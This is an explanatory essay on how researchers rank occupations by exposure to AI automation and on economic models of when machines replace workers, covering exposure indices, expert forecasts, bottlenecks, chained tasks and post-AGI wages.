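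Incomes could be very unequal even if the average were high. Authenticity and status tend to favour a few stars, because one singer can entertain millions. If ten stars took half of the original $2 million, they would earn $100,000 each and the other 90 workers about $11,000. The share spent on human services could also fall. A parent would choose a $75-an-hour human tutor over a seven-cent machine only if the human part of the lesson were worth nearly $75 an hour to them. And if machine owners received most of the income, the number of well-paid human jobs would depend on how much personal service those owners wanted.

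The change would also have to be enormous. American public schools have about 3.2 million teachers for some 49 million pupils, or one for every 15. If parents insisted on one for every five, schools would need about 6.6 million more teachers, equal to roughly 4% of employed Americans. Employing half the workforce would take about a dozen expansions of that size. Childcare, nursing and care for the elderly could provide some of them, since many families would like more of each than they can afford. But governments pay for much of this work, so its growth would depend on taxes as well as demand.

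## Ranking occupations: exposure scores and expert forecasts

To predict which jobs machines could take first, researchers have to combine judgements about each occupation's physical, cognitive and social work into one score. Frey and Osborne did this in 2013 for 702 American occupations and concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Most newer rankings use the same O*NET data, but many put the jobs in nearly the opposite order.

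### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne expected three kinds of work to be hard to automate. They thought engineers with enough data could already automate almost everything else. O*NET doesn't record how easy a job is to automate, so they chose nine of its measures to represent these three kinds of work.

| Barrier | O*NET measures |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces and awkward positions |
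| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of the fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Noticing how others react; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

O*NET gives example tasks for different levels of each skill. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates quickly is medium, and performing open-heart surgery is high.

Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought the best computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

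A statistical program called a classifier then learned how the labels depended on the nine measures. It gave each occupation a score, f, and converted the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−f), so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 0.85 becomes 70%.

The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it gave the higher score to the one labelled 1 about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were correct. If the researchers had wrongly thought all driving jobs were easy to automate, the classifier would have learned the same mistake.

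The classifier scored all 702 occupations, and those with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American jobs. Occupations between 30% and 70% accounted for another 19%, and those below 30% for 33%. The famous 47% is therefore the share of jobs in occupations above a cut-off, not a forecast of how many workers will lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do the high-risk jobs in "perhaps a decade or two". They expected a first wave in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown until engineers overcame the three barriers.

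The labels also depend on who gives them. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), other people classified the same training set, and experts in AI and robotics thought fewer of the occupations were at risk than non-experts did.

### Workers with the same job title

In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They estimated the probability of automation for each worker instead of each occupation, using a survey in which workers described their own work. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, had a 98% probability in Frey and Osborne's ranking, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact.

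By this method, only about 9% of jobs in 21 mostly rich countries were at high risk. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives a range of 9% to 14% for such estimates. The 14% figure comes from a later study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini.

The drop from 47% to 9% probably exaggerates the disagreement. Suppose an occupation has 100 clerks and an automation probability of 74%, so all 100 count as high-risk. Of these, 40 do mostly paperwork and have a probability of 95%, while 60 spend much of their time with clients and have a probability of 60%. If the two groups are scored separately, only 40 clerks count as high-risk, although the average is still 74%. Arntz and colleagues also built on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so any mistakes in the original labels would affect their results too.

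### Exposure to language models

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each O*NET task without lowering the quality. Both human raters and GPT-4 rated the tasks.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink explain that each task gets one of three labels, depending on whether a model can save the time on its own, only with extra software built around it, or not at all. Researchers can then give the tasks that need extra software full weight, half weight or no weight. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a model could speed up two on its own and four more with extra software, the occupation's exposure is 60%, 40% or 20%, respectively.

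*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) repeats two results that became well known. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. A pharmacist, with 20 tasks on O*NET's list, would count towards the 80% if AI could speed up just two of them, such as keeping records and writing educational material.

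Neither figure is the share of work that AI could do. Suppose somebody works 40 hours a week, divided equally among their tasks. Halving the time spent on exposed tasks saves two hours, or 5% of the week, if 10% of the tasks are exposed, and ten hours if half are. In the second case, the employer might need fewer people, but a person still does part of every task.

### Why the order reversed

Frey and Osborne ranked occupations with higher pay and more education as less at risk, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure was highest in well-paid jobs that require a degree.

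Dishwashers and fashion designers have roughly swapped places. Frey and Osborne used dishwashers as an example of a job at risk because it needs little social intelligence, and fashion designers as one protected by creativity. In the index from *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026), fashion designers have the sixth-highest score of 923 occupations, and dishwashers score zero.

The technology changed in ways Frey and Osborne did not expect. They thought the main obstacle to creative software was that people couldn't state what they value precisely enough for a programmer to encode it, but models have since learned a good deal of this from examples. They also wrote that persuasion would not soon be automated. Chat programs at the time could not convince the judges of an annual Turing test contest that they were human, but by 2026 AI was more persuasive in writing than champion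 debaters.

The two studies also covered different technologies. Frey and Osborne asked about all computer-controlled equipment, including robots, which they expected to spread through cleaning and food preparation. Eloundou and colleagues asked only about language models and software built on them, so a dishwasher's job would score zero however good robots became. Low scores for manual jobs in rankings based on language models are therefore not evidence that robots are far from doing those jobs.

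### Two attempts to look further ahead

A ranking of what GPT-4 could speed up goes out of date when a better model appears. Schaal tried to avoid this by scoring what makes a task easy or hard for machines in general, following Erdil's explanation of Moravec's paradox. Three AI models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors, with 2 meaning easiest to automate. The instructions included these examples:

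| Factor | Example scored 0 | Example scored 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance variance: how much trained workers differ | Drawing blood | Designing trading strategies |
| Data: how many digital examples exist | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Debugging software |
| Tacit knowledge: how little experience the task needs | Inspecting a venue for an event | Copying paper forms into a spreadsheet |
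| Algorithmic gap: how small the brain's advantage is | Repairing household plumbing | Writing software documentation |

A task's score is the average of the four, and tasks that O*NET labels as core count double in the occupation's score. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers scored near the top, and riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters near the bottom. Management, science and technology were the most exposed groups, while maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least. Exposure mostly rose with pay.

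Two tasks can have the same average score for very different reasons. Typing forms into a spreadsheet might score 0 for variance, 1 for data, 2 for tacit knowledge and 2 for the algorithmic gap, an average of 1.25. Designing a large software system might score 2, 1, 0 and 2, which also averages 1.25. An employer could hand the typing to a machine because it takes little experience, whereas the design work depends on judgement that senior engineers can't easily explain. In Schaal's results, tacit-knowledge scores tended to be higher where the other three scores were lower.

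Schaal notes that the results fit Erdil's predictions, though the AI raters' instructions already contained the theory. Schaal also acknowledges that examples such as debugging may have raised the scores of similar jobs.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index measures how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets feedback. An AI model first judged whether each of 17,951 tasks needs a physical body. If so, the task scored zero, which happened to 43.9% of the tasks with valid scores. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties:

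- how reliably somebody could check the result
- how cheaply a computer could simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information the AI could see
- how much the task varies from case to case
- how long a chain of decisions it needs
- how quickly and precisely feedback arrives
- whether software can reach the necessary tools
- whether the task leaves a product that somebody can inspect

The score is (average − 1)/9 × 100, so an average rating of 7 becomes about 67. If every digital task in an occupation scored 67, but physical tasks made up half of the job by importance, the occupation would score about 33.

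Across 894 occupations, computing and mathematical jobs had the highest average exposure, at 56.1, followed by office support at 53.2 and business and finance at 50.4. Construction was lowest, at 7.6. Data entry scored highest of any single occupation, at 76.1, and 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, scored zero. Exposure rose with pay from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then fell to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth, whereas in Schaal's index it kept rising.

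Much of the agreement between this index and Eloundou's is only that physical work scores low, which follows almost automatically from asking about software. The correlation between occupations' scores is 0.91, using the version of Eloundou's index that counts tasks needing extra software at half weight, but it fell to 0.38 when Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the tasks that failed the physical test. Scores for office and creative work often differ between the two indices. Language models can save editors and physicists time, but it is hard to give a model reliable feedback on what they produce. Air traffic control involves little writing but produces quick, clear feedback.

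### Allowing for risk

The rankings so far give little weight to the harm a mistake could do. Gao and Huang had AI models rate 2,087 work activities from 0 to 3 on how well AI can do them and from 1 to 5 on the consequences of failure. If failure could injure or kill someone, the activity scores zero. If it could lead to serious litigation, the score can't exceed 0.3, because a person would have to check the work and take responsibility.

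A task then gets the lowest score among its activities. If AI could safely do four of a task's five activities but the fifth could kill somebody, the task scores zero instead of the average of 0.8. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. Oral surgeons and dishwashers both score zero, for different reasons.

Gao and Huang also asked 31 experts to rate 100 of the activities. The experts mostly agreed with the AI models about what AI could do, but agreed with them less about risk. Where the models disagreed most with each other, experts in law, management and related fields gave an average risk of 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51.

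Only 41 occupations, or 4.4%, scored at least 0.6, which Gao and Huang call high exposure. With a cut-off of 0.3, the share would be 48.6%. They describe the numbers in their scoring method as rules of thumb. When they tried looser and stricter versions, the scores changed but the order of occupations hardly changed, so the order is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Gupta and Kumar penalise the same obstacles much less. In their index, a need for physical presence cuts one part of a task's score by 40%, and legal accountability cuts it by 30%. They also multiply the score by an assumed rate of adoption. They looked at 236 occupations in finance, law, health, sales and office work, leaving out construction and most other manual work. Using a cut-off of 0.35, they put 93.2% of these occupations at moderate risk or higher in the San Francisco area by 2030. A program applies the penalties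 by searching for keywords, so it counts "negotiate prices" as a social task but misses consulting clients to resolve problems after a sale.

### A programmer and a dishwasher in the rankings

The table shows where the main rankings place programmers and dishwashers. Some of the entries for programmers are for related jobs or a wider group.

| Ranking | Programmer | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 48%, medium risk | 77%, high risk |
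| Eloundou and colleagues | Software developers among the most exposed | No exposed tasks |
| Schaal | In one of the most exposed groups | Physical tasks generally low |
| Tomei and Klein Teeselink | In the highest group, averaging 56.1 | 0 |
| Gao and Huang | Database architects 0.64, data scientists 0.71 | 0 |

Frey and Osborne foresaw that large databases of code could eventually allow software to learn to write programs to order. But none of their nine measures covers how much data a job produces or how easily a computer can check the work, so their classifier could not use either factor.

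Programmers also rank first among 748 occupations in *Who Delegates to AI?*, which looks for signs that people have handed tasks to AI. It compares O*NET's tasks with about 888,000 sets of instructions that people wrote for AI agents and published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These instructions are better evidence of use than a rating, but programmers are much more likely than dishwashers or lawyers to publish anything on GitHub.

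The same study compared its ranking with Frey and Osborne's by dividing the number of occupations near the top of both lists by the number near the top of at least one. The result was 0.33, about what two unrelated rankings would give. If each ranking puts half of all occupations in its top group at random, about a quarter will be in both groups and three quarters in at least one.

### AI models as raters

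Paying people to rate 19,000 tasks is expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI models instead. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave Eloundou's instructions to three leading models. The models agreed on as few as 57% of the tasks, and the average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another. The choice of model could change whether exposure appeared to reduce employment in a county. FT中文网's *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10% exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude.

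Yin and colleagues also call the approach circular because the technology being studied is also the measuring tool (quoted in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*). They recommend reporting results from several models.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink did this and found much more agreement, with correlations of about 0.97 between their main model's occupation scores and those of two others. Their more detailed instructions may have helped. But a correlation mainly shows whether models rank occupations similarly. If one model gave every occupation three times another's score, the correlation would be perfect despite very different estimates of how much work was exposed. The models also agreed on about 94% of decisions about whether a task is physical, and those decisions account for many of the zeros.

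An AI rater can also make crude mistakes. One of Schaal's three models rated almost any job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, which helped put pharmacy technicians in the top five. It also rated histology technicians as highly exposed, though they prepare tissue samples for the microscope and score zero on the reinforcement-learning index. Human experts have biases too. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that they may be too optimistic about AI, or may underestimate its future abilities by considering only what it can do now.

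A better method is to have AI do the tasks and ask people who know the work to judge the results. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 such judgements from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This standard is close to Nilsson's "acceptable" work.

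Mertens and colleagues found that models were improving on many tasks at once instead of suddenly mastering a few. If they are right, the exact ranking of text-based jobs may not matter much, because machines will be able to do many of them at about the same time. The study's tests don't cover physical work, so they can't show when machines will be able to do the jobs at the bottom of the newer rankings.

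### What AI researchers forecast

Katja Grace and colleagues ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do various kinds of work, rather than scoring tasks. Their largest survey, in 2023, got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

The surveys ask about four occupations by name. In 2016, the researchers surveyed gave machines an even chance of outperforming truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They expected machines to take even longer to outperform AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of their paper that by 2023 the dates for the first three occupations had moved later, while the date for AI researchers had moved earlier.

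The 2023 survey also asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. They named computing and mathematical jobs most often (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). The reinforcement-learning index puts the same computing and mathematical group first. The respondents may have overrated the difficulty of their own work, which they know best. But some may have reasoned that once machines can do AI research, they will soon learn everything else, so AI research could be among the last jobs automated even if that happened quite soon.

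A much larger puzzle is the difference between the surveys' forecasts for tasks and for occupations. The surveys asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of each.

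| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should not be later than the one for tasks. In the 2023 forecasts, it was 69 years later. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

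Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, and somebody who has just thought about surgery may expect full automation to take longer. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Finally, some may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to estimate when machines could do the work.

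The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, and half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. For machines doing every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Because such a small change can double the answer, a date like 2047 is only a rough guide. Changes between surveys with the same wording are better evidence of how opinion is moving, and both forecasts moved much earlier from 2022 to 2023.

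### Early forecasts and newer ones

Some of the 2023 forecasts predicted far slower progress than occurred. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years later. The same respondents expected AI to need 17 years to install the wiring in a new house.

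Forecasters have also been too optimistic, judging by later forecasts. The expected dates for 15 of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had moved later by 2022 and 2023. More recent forecasts that were wrong have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

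As of early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the latest large survey of experts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Newer forecasts come from a smaller panel of experts and superforecasters who answer questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, reports that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

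*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Grace's standard is harder to meet because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet the panel's date is three years later than Grace's. The two groups contain different kinds of forecasters, and the superforecasters on the newer panel may be repeating the mistake Todd found.

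People's forecasts for their own jobs differ even more. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that over half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could do at least four fifths of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. The staff know the technology better and may also be more inclined to believe in it. Many of them also write software, which is near the top of most of the newer rankings, so part of the gap may come from the jobs the two groups do.

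## From capability to replacement: costs, bottlenecks and demand

Most of these forecasts concern what machines will be able to do. Employers may start using a new ability years later, or never, depending on what the machine costs, how the tasks in a job fit together and how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economic models that include these factors can predict a very different order of automation from the one in the exposure rankings.

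### When a machine is cheaper than a worker

The economist Joseph Zeira published a simple model of automation in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the idea two decades later. In these models, the economy makes goods by completing many tasks. For any task that machines are able to do, a firm can use a person or a machine, and it automates the task if

c < w / a

where c is what the machine costs per unit of work, w is the worker's hourly wage and a is the number of units the worker completes in an hour. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 15 invoices in that time, each invoice costs $2 in wages. The firm will automate the task if a machine can process an invoice for less than $2. In a country where clerks earn $6 an hour, the same invoice costs 40 cents in wages, so a machine that costs $1 per invoice would replace the first clerk but not the second.

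Cost makes a large difference in physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, but that they are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Prices could fall faster if companies make many more robots. For now, a ranking based only on what robots can do puts warehouse workers far closer to replacement than a ranking based on cost would.

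Automation also changes workers' share of the economy's income. Suppose production requires ten tasks, firms spend the same amount on each, and people do six of them. Workers then receive 60% of income. If machines take over two more tasks, workers' share falls to 40%. Total pay can still rise, but only if cheaper production raises output by more than half, because 40% of 150 is the same as 60% of 100. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" technologies, which are just cheap enough to replace a worker but save too little to make output grow much.

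New tasks can restore the demand for labour. If five new tasks appear and people are better at all of them, people do nine tasks out of 15 and labour's share returns to 60%. Loading canisters for Walgreens' robots is a small example of a new task. The model doesn't guarantee that new tasks will appear as fast as machines take over old ones, or that people will be better at them. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sees two questions dividing the debate about AI and jobs: how strong job creation will be, and how soon AI will be able to do many tasks reliably. It places the investor Marc Andreessen among "the excited" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among "the alarmed".

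### Comparative advantage can save a job but not its pay

A person can keep a job even when a machine is better at everything. Suppose a person can write one report or make one home visit in an hour, while a machine that costs $10 an hour can write 20 reports or make two visits. A report by machine then costs 50 cents and a visit costs $5, so a person can earn at most 50 cents an hour writing reports but up to $5 an hour making visits.

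In the time each needs for one visit, the machine could write ten reports and a person only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in visits, although the machine is twice as fast at them. Each visit by a person frees half an hour of machine time, enough to write ten reports worth $5 in total.

If the price of a machine-hour falls to $2, people keep the same comparative advantage and still make the visits. But a machine visit now costs $1, so nobody will pay a person more than $1 an hour unless the customer wants a human visitor. The number of jobs hasn't changed, but the most a worker can earn has fallen by 80%.

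Whether this makes workers poorer depends on what they buy. At the maximum wage, an hour's pay buys ten reports both before and after the change, because reports have become cheaper too. But rent might not fall, and if it stays at $800 a month, a worker who could pay it with 160 hours of visits at $5 an hour would need 800 hours at $1, which is more than there are in a month.

### Bottlenecks and the demand for more

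Reports and visits are separate products, so a customer can buy one without the other. In most jobs, though, a worker has to complete several tasks to produce anything useful. Suppose a job has ten tasks that take an hour each, and a machine makes the worker ten times faster at nine of them. Those nine now take 0.9 hours in total, so the job takes 1.9 hours instead of ten. Output per worker rises about 5.3 times, and the tenth task goes from 10% of the worker's time to 53%. That task is a bottleneck. Even if the other nine took no time, it would still take an hour, so output could rise at most tenfold.

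Employment in this job grows only if customers buy more than 5.3 times as much. A firm with 100 workers would need 57 if its sales tripled, and 190 if they rose tenfold.

How much sales grow depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes all its savings on to customers, employment is multiplied by h^(1−E), where E is the elasticity and h is the new labour time as a fraction of the old, here 0.19. If E is 1, employment stays the same.

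But wages are rarely the only cost. The table shows how many of the 100 workers the firm would need if wages made up all of its costs or half of them, with its other costs per unit unchanged.

| Elasticity of demand | Workers needed if wages are the only cost | Workers needed if wages are half of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 229 | 41 |

When wages are half of costs, the price falls by about 40% instead of 81%, and the elasticity would have to exceed 3.2 for employment to grow. Employment can therefore fall even when people buy much more of a product because it has become cheaper.

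A bottleneck can also limit a whole economy if tasks substitute poorly, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for too little of another. Economists often describe this with the formula

Y = [s·x^ρ + (1 − s)·z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, s is the share of tasks that machines have sped up, x is how much of each of those tasks gets done, and z is how much of each remaining task gets done. The number ρ is below zero when tasks substitute poorly, and the lower it is, the worse they substitute. As x grows without limit, x^ρ shrinks to nothing and output approaches (1 − s)^(1/ρ)·z. If machines have sped up 90% of tasks and ρ is −1, output can rise at most tenfold, as in the ten-task job. If ρ is −3, it can only a little more than double. If ρ were above zero, there would be no ceiling.

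Speeding up the bottleneck can therefore be worth more than further progress elsewhere. In the ten-task job, making the worker ten times faster at the last task multiplies output by as much as making the other nine instantaneous did. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, attributes a similar conclusion about research to the economist Ben Jones. Even unlimited AI intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and people willing to adopt the results, so being able to do many kinds of research task matters more than being brilliant at a few.

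Research may already be meeting this limit. As AI makes it easier to generate ideas, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders.

A backlog of untested ideas can grow even while science speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to have 10 ideas a month and test 8 of them, and now has 20 and tests 12. Its backlog grows by 8 a month instead of 2, although it is testing 50% more ideas. The growing backlog suggests that tests are scarcer than ideas, which gives the laboratory more reason to hire somebody who can run experiments than somebody who can suggest them.

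### Chained tasks

In the basic task model, a firm can compare a person with a machine one task at a time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may not work when somebody has to check the machine's work. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents the findings. An AI system could do the three middle steps in a row, and the data scientist would check only the report. In the paper's model, checking such a "chain" takes the same effort however many steps it has.

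A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do more cheaply. Suppose the analysis takes the data scientist 15 minutes, the report takes an hour, and checking the AI's work takes 20 minutes. The AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and whenever it fails, the data scientist has it try again and repeats the check. The AI's own time costs nothing.

| Who does the work | Average time for the data scientist |
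|---|---|
| Person does both steps | 75 minutes |
| AI does the analysis, person writes the report | 82 minutes |
| Person does the analysis, AI writes the report | 37 minutes |
| AI does both, with a check after each | 44 minutes |
| AI does both, with one check at the end | 25 minutes |

Taken alone, the analysis takes 15 minutes by hand and 22 with the AI. But the cheapest arrangement gives it to the AI, because this avoids a separate step for the person and adds no checking. Comparative advantage in a single step is therefore not enough to predict whether a person or the AI will do it.

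Chains also mean that slow progress in AI can have little effect on a job for years and then reorganise it quickly. If the AI were right about the analysis only 30% of the time, the data scientist would keep doing that step. The same would be true at 55%, but at about 60% it would become worthwhile to hand over the step completely.

The order of the steps matters too. If AI can do three steps in a row, somebody has to check its work only once, rather than the three times needed when a person has to do something between each step. Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore gain very different amounts from AI.

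To test these ideas, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings with data on how people use Anthropic's models. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they took it from documented business processes and, for O*NET occupations, had a language model infer it. They found that steps done by AI came in unbroken runs far more often than expected by chance. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step when it did the neighbouring steps, and it did a smaller share of the work where the steps it could do were scattered. Neighbouring steps may have other things in common, such as using the same software, so this doesn't prove that AI steps cluster because clustering reduces checking. Comparing similar steps in different workflows strengthens the evidence, but firms did not assign the steps at random.

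The weakest assumption is probably that a long chain of steps is as easy to check as a short one. In Epoch AI's trial, for example, a supervisor had to check a step before the write-up to catch GPT-6 Astra's mistake. If longer chains take longer to check, people will keep more of the middle steps.

### OpenAI's three questions

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) describes a classification of jobs based on how much of the work AI could do, whether the job still needs a person (for example, to answer for mistakes), and whether lower prices would bring in enough extra business to make up for each worker getting more done. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, applied the classification to 921 US occupations.

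| Group | Share of jobs | Can AI do much of the work? | Is a person still central? | Will demand grow enough? | OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Yes | No | No, or unclear | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Will reorganise | 24% | Yes | Yes | No | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Yes | Either | Yes | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
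| Less immediate change | 46% | Mostly no | Varies | Varies | Electricians, roofers |

This is more useful than exposure alone because it distinguishes data-entry clerks from lawyers, even though AI can do much of the work of both. It also shows that an occupation can lose jobs even when it still needs human workers. Courts may insist on human lawyers, but if each lawyer can handle twice as many cases and clients bring only 20% more, the profession needs 40% fewer lawyers.

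The demand estimates are rough, however. Richmond had an AI model estimate how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy within two to three years if the price fell by 10%. For teachers, the model's elasticities ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.72 in a study of Wisconsin that Richmond cites. Software developers are hard to classify because Richmond lists their work among the most responsive to price, which suggests growth, but OpenAI's summary gives them as an example of a job that will reorganise.

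None of the three questions covers whether the machine is cheaper than the worker. OpenAI acknowledges that employers still have to work this out. Richmond warns that the groups are not forecasts and may overstate how far AI will replace people, because they simplify how tasks fit together. In the high-risk group, AI could in theory help with tasks that take up 90% of working time, but Richmond estimates that people were using ChatGPT for only about 24%.

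### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

OpenAI's classification covers the next few years. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers the long run, after somebody has developed AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computing power, or "compute". For each kind of work,

X = L + Q / α

where X is how much of the work gets done, L is how much people do, Q is the compute that machines use for it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Until somebody works out how to automate that kind of work, α is infinite.

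Restrepo mainly assumes that every kind of work eventually has a finite α and that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which people and machines end up where they add most to output and earn what they add.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount while the economy grows indefinitely, and its price stays within bounds. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design and customer support.

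Restrepo proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep working beside them, and that some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Machines take on bottleneck work even when people have a comparative advantage in it. Suppose people have a comparative advantage in home visits and machines in writing reports, and 100 people make 100 visits an hour. As the number of machines grows, the economy produces more reports but no more visits. If visits are a bottleneck, customers eventually offer more than $5 for another one, so machines start making visits too. Human visitors can then earn at most $5 an hour.

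Now suppose visits are supplementary, and people want only 100 an hour at $3 each. Humans still do the whole job, but only because a machine would cost $2 more per visit than the visit pays.

In the long run, no worker earns more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Workers who compete with machines earn A × α per hour, where α is the number of units of compute needed to replace an hour of their work and A is the value of what each unit could produce elsewhere. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 200 units, and each could produce ten cents' worth of something else, the nurse earns $20 an hour. People in supplementary jobs that only humans do earn less than it would cost to replace them.

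Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If total wages level off at $30 trillion a year while output grows from $50 trillion to $3,000 trillion, labour's share falls from 60% to 1%, even though wages have not fallen.

This limit may be a long way off. Restrepo puts current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lowest figure, eight billion brains amount to 80,000 times current capacity, which machines would take about 16 years to reach if capacity doubled every year. But machines may need far less computation than a brain for many jobs, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, in which case wages would stop rising with the economy sooner. By comparison, in the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues,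 2026), labour's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than before AGI. Some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they would be better off there, the economy wasn't using them efficiently. The argument applies only to workers' total earnings, so a radiologist could lose as much as a plumber gains. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if other resources are scarce, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. The worker who couldn't pay the rent from home visits has this problem. The argument also doesn't account for monopoly. In another chapter of the same book, summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, Athey and Morton describe how dominant AI suppliers can take so much of the gain that a country importing their services ends up worse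 off.

The assumption that every α is finite is open to doubt where customers want a human to do the work. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing "human touch". He imagines an AI system that performs as well as the world's best therapists and is available at any hour, and asks whether anybody would still insist on a person. His view is plausible when people mainly want to get better, but compute can't supply the authenticity that readers want from a memoir. If people always spent a tenth of their income on work that only humans could do, labour's share of income would never fall below a tenth.

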